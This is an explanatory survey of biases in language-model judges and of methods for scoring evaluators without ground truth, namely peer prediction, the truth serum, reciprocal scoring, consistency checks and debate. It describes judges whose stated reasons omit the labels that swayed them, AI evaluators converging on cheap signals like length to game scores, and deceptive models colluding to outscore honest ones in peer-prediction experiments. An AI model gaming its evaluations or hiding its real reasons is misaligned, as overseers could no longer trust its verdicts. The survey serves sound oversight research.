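Researchers usually call a judge *biased* if its verdict changes when they change a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a formal version. Let x be a question with its answer, s(x) the judge's score, and T a change that leaves the facts and logic of the answer intact. An unbiased judge then satisfies

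average of s(T(x)) = average of s(x).

The standard test follows from this definition. Researchers add a cue to an answer, such as extra words or a citation, and see whether the verdict changes. Judges also change some verdicts when they receive exactly the same prompt twice, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat.

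If a cue changes 26 verdicts in 100 and a plain repeat changes 10, the excess is 16.

It is hard to change an answer's length or tone without also changing its quality. A language model that lengthens an explanation may add a helpful example, and one that makes it angrier may make it harder to follow. In either case, the judge would be right to change its verdict. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that their rewrites of length and tone preserved the quality of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites they used may have changed more than intended.

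### Length

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists by adding reworded copies of the same items. As judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A preference for length could also distort public rankings such as AlpacaEval, which used a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a reference model. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed in 2024 that one model's win rate could rise from about 23% when they told it to be concise to about 64% when they told it to be detailed.

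By April 2026 the pattern was less uniform. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer expanded the other to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
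| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score reflects a difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs, so its preference for brevity is much less certain than Llama's preference for padding. Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Even the judges that favored padding therefore usually penalized missing content.

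The newest judges seem less likely to choose an answer when it is padded. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 maths and science questions. Each question came with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. Padding the clearer answer reduced how often the median 2026 judge chose it from 97% to 85%, but raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 86% to 95%.

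It is debatable whether the new judges' reaction is a bias. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but someone asking the price of a pen could reasonably prefer an answer without filler.

### Confidence

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a judge favors confident wording. The wrong answer uses assertive phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while the right answer uses hedged ones such as "It is possible that". A judge can also fail this test because it can't identify the right answer, so evaluators need to compare its verdicts with those it gives when both answers are worded neutrally.

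According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues found that claims of quality can raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored the same answer nearly 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale when they added a statement that the answer had been carefully revised and professionally refined. These judges are older or smaller models, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test the 2026 judges for this bias.

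A preference for confidence would be especially harmful when evaluating long-horizon outcomes. An honest forecast of how a preschool will affect its pupils' earnings at 30 has to be uncertain. A proper scoring rule penalises exaggerated confidence, but a judge that favours confident answers would reward it. An AI adviser trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to express more confidence than the evidence supports.

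### Authority

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah added source or date labels to 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The difference was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 16 points.

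Neither judge ever mentioned a label in the reasons it gave. The reasons referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

The labels had some relevance, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right about things the judge can't check. Leaving the labels out of the stated reasons is harder to defend, because an official who read those reasons to check the judge's work would not learn what had influenced it. However, the prompt asked only for a brief reason, and both models are now old.

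Newer judges are better at resisting some cues of this kind. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. This claim changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim and dismissed it because popularity doesn't measure accuracy. The example doesn't show that judges also mention the cues that do sway them.

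A judge may be misled even when it can check the evidence itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes two judges that could inspect a database to see whether an AI system had moved its contents correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert. That judge deferred to the assessment and gave the system a failing grade.

The 2026 judges tended to mark down answers with invented citations. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the better answer, the median judge's accuracy fell from 67% to 31%. When they added one to the worse answer, accuracy rose to 89%. In a benchmark that put citations only on worse answers, this distrust would therefore have looked like good judgement. The distrust may be sensible, since some of the citations were absurd, such as an invented Nelson Mandela quotation in an answer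 about young birds leaving the nest. Testing whether judges also mark down honest sources would require real citations.

### Formatting and tone

Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content in *markdown*, a way of adding headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting had a larger effect than padding for every judge except Llama. If two chatbots give equally good advice, a judge could easily prefer the one that uses more bullet points.

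Emotional tone strongly affects the 2026 judges. When the better answer to a maths or science question was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Whether that is an error depends on what the judge is for. An angry answer that asks the reader "Do I have to spell it out for you?" can contain perfect arithmetic, so a judge of correctness shouldn't penalise the tone, but a judge of customer service should.

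### A judge's own writing

Judges may also favour answers they wrote themselves. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own text better than chance, and that models trained to recognise it more accurately also favoured it more strongly. This seems to depend on the text itself rather than a general preference for AI writing, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less likely to choose a story when it was labelled as written by a language model.

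Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be better than the alternatives. The judge may also mark its own mistake as correct for the same reason it made the mistake. Researchers therefore need an independent standard, such as ratings by people who don't know which model wrote each answer.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares a language-model judge's scores with human ratings of outputs made with GPT and Claude models. The judge gave the GPT outputs an average of 3.85 and the Claude outputs 3.56, while human raters gave them 3.52 and 3.40. The judge ranked the two families in the same order as people did, but the gap between its scores was more than twice as large, at 0.29 compared with 0.12. Any feature common to GPT outputs could have caused the wider gap, so it isn't necessarily self-preference. The judge's scores also correlated only weakly with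 people's, at 0.30 on average across three tasks.

### What happens inside a judge

Most tests compare a judge's verdicts with and without a cue. Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens in between. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. For each type of cue, they collected cases where the cue had clearly changed the score and worked out the typical difference it made to the activations. They then added that difference to the activations for answers without the cue:

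h′ = h + αv

where h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction of the difference and α sets its strength. For the three negative cues they tested, adding v to the activations for clean answers lowered the scores, as the cue itself would have done. Subtracting it from the activations for answers with the cue brought the scores almost back to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the scores were not simply reacting to any disturbance.

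The direction for one type of cue worked only partly for another. This suggests that no single internal adjustment would remove every bias, and someone has to think of a cue before they can find its direction.

The same measurements can help detect unreliable scores. A predictor based on them was tested on pairs of judgements from three new sets of questions. In each pair, a cue had lowered one score but not the other. The predictor identified the lowered score about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. Xu and colleagues took these measurements on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most organisations that use commercial judges don't have access to the models' activations.

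In ordinary tests of seven judges, Xu and colleagues also found that unfavourable cues changed scores more than favourable ones. On average, GPT-4.1 took off 0.36 points for unfavourable cues and added only 0.02 for favourable ones. Some favourable cues even lowered scores. For example, a note that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by nearly half a point.

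### Whether people share these preferences

A judge may have learned a preference from people or developed one of its own. The difference matters because developers usually check judges against human ratings. If the raters share a judge's bias, this check can't reveal it, and a judge that corrected the bias would appear less accurate.

People seem to share language-model judges' preference for confidence. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues had language models write more and less assertive answers, and found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and language-model judges.

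For other features, judges go further than people:

| Feature | Judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers in spoken dialogues | +17.3 points | +12.9 points |
| Markdown rather than plain prose | Chosen 73–97% of the time by four of five judges | Chosen 57% of the time |
| Stories by "reasoning" models | Chosen 98.3% of the time | Chosen 55.2% of the time |

The figures for dialogues come from *MTalk-Bench* (2025). Those for markdown come from Soumik, who compared the judges with only two people on 30 pairs, so the human figure is rough. Only GPT-4o among his judges chose markdown about as often as the people did.

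*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. People disagreed about which stories were better, but a language-model judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, partly because of surface style. The same judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories. A judge validated on one generation of models may therefore be unreliable on the next, which writes differently.

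### How well corrections work

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length with a regression. The idea is to estimate how much length affects the judge's verdicts and then predict what the verdicts would be if both answers were equally long. In a simplified version,

log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer = a + b × d

where d is how many hundred words longer the model's answer is than the reference answer. Suppose the data give a = −0.2 and b = 0.3. When the model's answers are 200 words longer, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which means a win rate of about 60%. Setting d to zero leaves −0.2, or about 45%. The model therefore appeared to be better than the reference only because it wrote more.

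The actual correction also accounts for each question's difficulty. With it, the win rate ranged from about 42% to 52% when the model was asked for concise or detailed answers, instead of from 23% to 64%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

However, the regression doesn't separate padding from substance. If longer answers win because they contain more useful detail, the correction removes credit they deserve. This is a bigger problem for judges that penalise padding but reward completeness, because a single number b represents both effects. The correction also doesn't adjust for unmeasured features.

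Some cues are easier to remove. Early judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt, and swapping two answers changed 37 more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts in every 100 than chance would explain. For the 2026 judges, the figure is at most 6. But it is between 8 and 24 for eight new models that return a probability instead of writing an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found these models to be 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias completely but doubles the cost.

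Rubrics and step-by-step reasoning help with some judges. Soumik tested both on 400 comparisons that people had also judged. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people from 58% to 65%, while a rubric alone raised it to 60%. Combining the two and showing each pair in both orders raised it to about 70%. None of the methods significantly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large, and no method consistently reduced the preference for longer answers.

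Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found larger gains with a small model, Qwen 3 4B. Its average accuracy across four kinds of comparison rose from 79% to 84% with a rubric and to 90% with reasoning. When they padded the worse answer, the model kept 74% of its verdicts without reasoning and 83% with it.

Rubrics were more accurate than reasoning on safety questions, at 95% against 88%. Those rubrics listed what a proper refusal of a dangerous request should contain. A rubric is therefore most useful when people can say in advance what makes an answer good, which they struggle to do for hard-to-measure outcomes.

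### Flaws that are hard to see

A judge could ignore length, confidence, authority and formatting and still miss the most important difference between two answers. Suppose two chatbots advise a woman on whether to take a job abroad, and only one considers how the move would affect her teenage son. If the judge gives that consideration no weight, changing the length or tone of the answers will not reveal the flaw in its judging.

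To find out whether a judge ignores something that matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the verdict changes. Lukassen and colleagues did this for one kind of flaw, using answers whose reasoning had become nonsense while the final result stayed correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the problem in about 35% of cases, and the 2026 judges missed it in 2% to 10%. But the nonsense was easy to spot, as in an explanation that used unicorn horns to calculate a magazine's price.

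Researchers can write such a test because they know what sound arithmetic looks like. To write one for the job abroad, they would need to know which consequences matter most to the woman and how likely each one is, which is what they wanted the judge to assess.

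## Scoring evaluators when no answer can be checked

When nobody knows the right verdict, researchers can still compare an evaluator's report with other evaluators' reports. *Peer prediction* is a family of methods that turn this comparison into a score. They are designed so that honest reporting earns the highest expected score, as it does under a proper scoring rule when the outcome is known.

Simply rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other doesn't work. If nearly everyone likes a product, a buyer who had a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so she would earn more by hiding what happened to her.

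### Scoring a report by what it predicts

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) found a way to score evaluators when no answer can be checked. They were mainly thinking of reviews of products, papers and proposals, but they also mention outcomes that arrive too late to motivate the people making judgements now.

In their method, a central body (the centre) collects a report from each rater and pairs her with another rater. It uses the first rater's report to work out how likely each possible report from the second rater is, then scores the first rater on that prediction:

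score = ln g(r | a)

where a is her report, r is the other rater's report, and g(r | a) is the probability the centre gives to r after seeing a. Other proper scoring rules would work too.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she tells the truth, the centre will also predict 54%, and her expected score is

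0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she claims to have had a good experience, the centre will predict 71%, which she thinks is too high. Her expected score is then

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

She does better by telling the truth, even though her report will probably differ from the other buyer's.

The method assumes that the centre knows how common good products are and how often each kind of product gives a good experience, and that the raters share these beliefs. A website with thousands of old reviews could estimate these figures, but a government that wants to know whether a new kind of school helps children live good lives would have much less data for such estimates.

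Another weakness is that honesty is not the only *equilibrium*, meaning a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by departing from alone. If every buyer always reports a good experience, whatever actually happened, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34. When everyone is honest, the average score is −0.63. Buyers would therefore score higher if they all stopped reporting anything useful.

### The Bayesian truth serum

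Also in 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which doesn't require the centre to know anyone's beliefs in advance. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. In its simplest form, someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

where x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and p_j is this person's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

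Suppose a survey asks residents whether a new park has made their lives better. The average prediction is that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 from the first term, and a no earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

Residents don't know these numbers when they answer. But a woman who has benefited from the park has some evidence that other people have too, and residents who haven't benefited lack that evidence. She should expect the average prediction to be too low, so yes is her best answer. By the same reasoning, someone who hasn't benefited should say no.

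This reasoning assumes that people start with the same beliefs and that those who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. The guarantee also requires a very large number of respondents. Later researchers adapted the method for small groups, but some of these versions have drawbacks. In one, people can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer, regardless of what they think. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

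The truth serum is useful for hard-to-measure outcomes because it doesn't require a correct answer to exist. For the same reason, it can only reward people for saying what they think. If residents overlook the park's effect on their health, their honest answers will omit it.

### Subtracting agreement expected by chance

Evaluators also have to do the work of forming an opinion. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a method for online workers and students grading one another, who might otherwise save effort by calling everything good. It uses the fact that each person judges several items. Applied to people who read policies and call each one good or bad, the score is

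score = A − B

where A is 1 if two readers give the same verdict on a policy and 0 if they don't. B is how often they would agree by chance. If they call shares a and b of their other policies good, then

B = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The centre calculates a and b from policies that the two readers did not both judge.

Suppose two readers judge many policies, half of which are good, and each reader is right 80% of the time. They agree on a policy when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time. Each calls half the policies good, so their verdicts on *different* policies match 50% of the time. Honest readers therefore score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average.

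If both readers call everything good, they always agree on the same policy, but their verdicts on different policies also always match, so they score zero. A reader who tosses a coin while the other works honestly also scores zero.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that it is an equilibrium for readers to work hard and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. They assume that each item really is good or bad, that every item is equally likely to be good, and that readers who make an effort do better than guessing. They also assume that readers make their mistakes independently. Two readers who were each right 80% of the time but always made the same mistakes would score 0.50, which is higher than if their mistakes were independent.

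### When readers report the length instead

The proof also assumes that a reader can report only her judgement of quality or a random guess. In practice, she can see many other things at a glance. Suppose that half the policy documents are long, that length has nothing to do with quality, and that both readers ignore quality and call a policy good if its document is long.

| What both readers do | Agreement on the same policy | Agreement across different policies | Average score |
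|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Call everything good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Report whether the document is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Reporting length earns a reader nearly three times the score of honest work and takes almost no effort. If one reader went back to judging quality while her partner kept reporting length, her score would fall to zero, because their verdicts would match only half the time.

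Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. Their result covers every method that scores people only on their reports and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how honest judgements would be distributed. For any such method, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to observe than by doing the work of evaluating. This happens because the method rewards reports that are related in the right way, whether quality or length relates them.

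The result doesn't mean people will always find the low-effort signal. Gao and colleagues note that experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results, with participants reporting honestly in some and colluding on uninformative answers in another. But AI evaluators trained on such a score wouldn't need to plan together to converge on a low-effort signal. Many language-model judges already favour features such as markdown, and if basing verdicts on one of these features made the judges agree more often, training would reinforce it.

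### Occasional checks against the truth

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to check some reports against a trusted evaluation and pay a flat rate for the rest. Suppose a checked report is scored as before, with the truth taking the place of the second reader. An honest reader matches the truth 80% of the time, so she scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A reader who reports length scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. If reading a policy properly costs her effort worth 0.03 points, honesty pays when

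p × 0.30 > 0.03,

where p is the chance of a check. Checking slightly more than 10% of reports is therefore enough, whatever the other readers do.

It may seem sensible to use peer prediction instead of a flat rate for the unchecked reports. In this example, that would make things much worse, because unchecked reports would then pay 0.50 for length and only 0.18 for honesty. Readers would prefer everyone to be honest only if

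p × 0.30 + (1 − p) × 0.18 − 0.03 > (1 − p) × 0.50,

which requires checking more than 56% of reports. Gao and colleagues showed that under natural conditions the flat rate needs no more checks than a hybrid built on any of the existing methods they covered. They had also used a flat-rate system for students' grading of one another in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

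Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as wasteful because a trusted person can verify only a tiny fraction of a large set of judgements. That is a real constraint when trusted evaluations are expensive. But their alternative looks cheaper only if readers share no easy signal, which seems unlikely for a policy document.

For outcomes that arrive late, the checks could mix old policies whose results are known with new ones. An evaluator must not be able to tell the old policies from the new, or it could work hard only on the old ones. Hiding the difference would be difficult if the evaluator were a language model that had read about the old policies in training. For outcomes with no agreed measurement, the best available check might be the verdict of a panel that had studied the policy for weeks. An evaluator would then learn to predict the panel's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

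### Peer prediction between language models

Language models make it possible to score whole paragraphs instead of one-word verdicts, because they can estimate how probable one piece of text is given another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) used them to extend peer prediction to written reviews. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, then used the idea to evaluate and train language models themselves. Their method works as follows:

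1. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question.
2. The researchers choose one answer as the *source* and another as the *target*.
3. Another model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target answer is, first without seeing the source and then after reading it.
4. The source earns the increase in log-probability:

   score = ln Pr(target | source) − ln Pr(target).

5. The researchers repeat this for every pair of participants and average each participant's scores.

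For example, if reading the source raises the expert's probability for the target answer from 10% to 25%, the source scores ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If reading it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the source scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The expert can be much weaker than the participants, despite its name, and nobody asks it which answer is right. In the experiments, it saw three earlier questions answered by two students called Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to Bob's answer. The idea is that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't solve it will struggle to predict the answer of someone who can.

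#### What the theorems cover

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how everyone will answer (a shared *prior*), honesty is an equilibrium and gives each model a score at least as high as any other equilibrium does. When everyone is honest, the expected score equals the *mutual information* between two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't make it reveal more about the other.

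However, the theorem assumes that each model starts with a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts. It doesn't cover a model that could report something else entirely, so the problem of easy shared signals remains. The mutual information between the two policy readers' reports is about 0.07 when they judge honestly and 0.69 when they report length. An expert that had learned to expect reports of length would therefore give them scores about ten times as high.

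A second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that the models' priors are independent draws from one population and don't vary without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in the sense that no model can expect to gain more than ε by deviating, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds if the number of experts and the number of participants are both at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

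where I limits how strongly any prior links two participants' answers, L limits how much priors differ, and K is the number of possible answers. With I + L = 2, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 experts and 1,500 participants. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert.

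#### Training and deception experiments

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including maths, medicine, law and philosophy. The models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter expert model scored Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to score higher.

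In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a conventional language-model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

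The experiment shows that training on the score can return a model to answers it could already give. It is weaker evidence that this training can teach a model anything new, since it had little effect on models that hadn't first learned to deceive.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deliberately false but convincing ones. Conventional judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer without the source, so the source makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source improves its prediction more and a deceptive one worsens it more.

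The pattern has exceptions. When an expert with 360 million parameters compared honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest version scored higher on 78.5% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, the honest version scored higher on only 44.3%. The largest participants in the deception tests had 27 billion parameters, so the tests don't show that the method would expose a deceptive model with 405 billion.

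Qiu and colleagues tested whether honest answers had won only because they resembled one another and most participants were honest. They saw the same trend when they used participants from different model families and, separately, when they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They also saw it with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

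Collusion was more of a problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

#### Questions with known answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers. The researchers hid the answers from the scoring method and used them only to check how well it worked. That was necessary for a convincing test, but it means the results don't directly show how well the method would work on questions nobody can check.

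The differences between subjects are a reason for caution. The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 across maths topics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' initial beliefs differ more outside science and maths. Whether someone has lived a good life seems closer to the humanities than to physics, so the method looks weakest on the hard-to-check questions for which evaluators most need it.

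### Forecasting other forecasters

Questions that resolve too late are easier to handle, because researchers can test a method on short-term questions first. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' forecasts instead of the outcome. In their first study, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

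Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why asking forecasters to guess what others think should produce accurate forecasts. Forecasters who can't coordinate need an obvious answer to converge on, and if each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate forecast is the natural choice. The method can also be used for conditional and counterfactual questions, such as how a policy that nobody adopted would have turned out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes using it for long-range scenarios and for judging how much different policies would reduce a risk.

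A forecaster can be penalised for using information that other forecasters lack. Suppose two teams forecast how much a preschool programme will raise its pupils' earnings at 30, and each forecaster's penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median. One forecaster has seen unpublished data suggesting a 4% rise, but expects the other team's median to be 1%. Her penalty would then be 9 if she reported 4% and zero if she reported 1%. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser avoided this problem for product reviews by having the centre that scores the reviewers use each report to update its prediction of another reviewer's report, but that requires knowledge the centre wouldn't have here.

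AI forecasters would add another difficulty, because two copies of the same model could predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly with little information about preschools. Reciprocal scoring would therefore need forecasters with different information and different ways of reasoning.

### Checking forecasts against one another

Researchers can also look for contradictions among a single forecaster's answers. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the preschool's pupils will earn at least 5% more at 30, and a 50% chance that they won't. These probabilities add up to 110%, but they should add up to 100%. If the model bought bets based on them, a trader could sell it a bet on each outcome, one for 60 cents and the other for 50 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. The trader would collect $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 10 cents.

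In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent language models' forecasts are. Their system automatically generates sets of logically related questions. For example, the chance that two things both happen should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. On questions whose outcomes became known, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. Researchers can measure consistency on the day a model makes its forecasts, so they don't have to wait for long-horizon questions to resolve.

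Removing a contradiction may improve forecasts only slightly, though. If the model changes 60% and 50% to 55% and 45%, its total Brier penalty falls by 0.005 whether or not earnings rise by 5%. A model that answered 10% and 90% would be just as consistent, but if earnings did rise by 5%, its total penalty would be 1.62 instead of about 0.41. Developers who rewarded only consistency could therefore end up with a model whose forecasts are consistent but badly wrong.

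Researchers can also apply consistency checks to outcomes with no agreed measurement. If an AI evaluator judges that one life went better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, at least one of its verdicts is probably wrong. But an evaluator can pass this test without judging well, for example by always preferring the life with the longer written description.

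## Critique and debate as aids to judgement

Critique and debate are meant to help a judge see what is wrong with an answer, even if the judge could not have produced a better one. Both rely on the premise that checking a flaw someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it.

The premise that mistakes are easier to confirm than to find works well for proofs. A reader could spend a day on a long proof without noticing that one line divides by a number that might be zero, but once a critic points to the line, she can confirm the mistake in a minute. This shows only that the proof fails, and the theorem may still be true.

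A long report is harder to judge because its worst flaw may be an omission. If a critic claims that a 300-page report on a new railway never mentions maintenance, a reader can search for the word. Deciding whether maintenance costs enough to change the report's conclusion takes more work.

The premise that a judge can check a critic's claims is weakest for a 20-year policy forecast. The judge can check an arithmetic error or a contradiction that the critic points out. But if the critic says the forecast underestimates how many teachers will resign, nobody can confirm that until the actual number is known.

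### Three ways to help a judge

- In *critique*, a model lists an answer's flaws for the judge.
- In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, and the hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth.
- In *decomposition*, a model or a person splits a large question into parts that are small enough for the judge to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard one.

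Debate usually involves decomposition too, because the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

### A debate about a missing cost

Suppose a policy brief recommends hiring 1,000 teachers for £48 million a year, and an official has to judge whether it omits a serious long-run cost. Two models debate the question.

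The critic says the brief ignores the teachers' pensions, which the government will be paying for decades. The defender points to a footnote showing that the total is £40 million in salaries plus £8 million in pension contributions. The official reads the footnote and sees that the defender is right.

The critic then argues that the contributions are too low, at 20% of salaries, because the pension scheme's latest valuation puts the cost of new staff's pensions at 28%. The defender replies that the 28% includes paying off an old deficit, which the new teachers didn't cause. The dispute now depends on one line of a published document, which the official looks up. The 28% excludes the old deficit, so the brief has left out 8% of £40 million, or £3.2 million a year.

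The official reached this figure by checking two short passages instead of auditing a pension scheme, but she still has to decide whether an extra 7% makes the omission serious. The 28% also depends on how long today's young teachers will live and how the scheme's investments will perform, and if the debaters had disagreed about either, she could not have looked up the answer. Nor would the debate have revealed a cost that both models missed.

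### The early experiments

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed that people given model-written critiques found more flaws in answers than people working alone. The assisted people used about as many critiques from the model as the total number of flaws that unaided people found, and they edited only 15.3% of those critiques. The largest increase was in coverage flaws, where an answer left something out, which is encouraging for work such as reviewing policy briefs. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better verdict.

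Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, stronger models made judges less accurate, though Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only method that significantly improved judges' accuracy as the debaters grew stronger.

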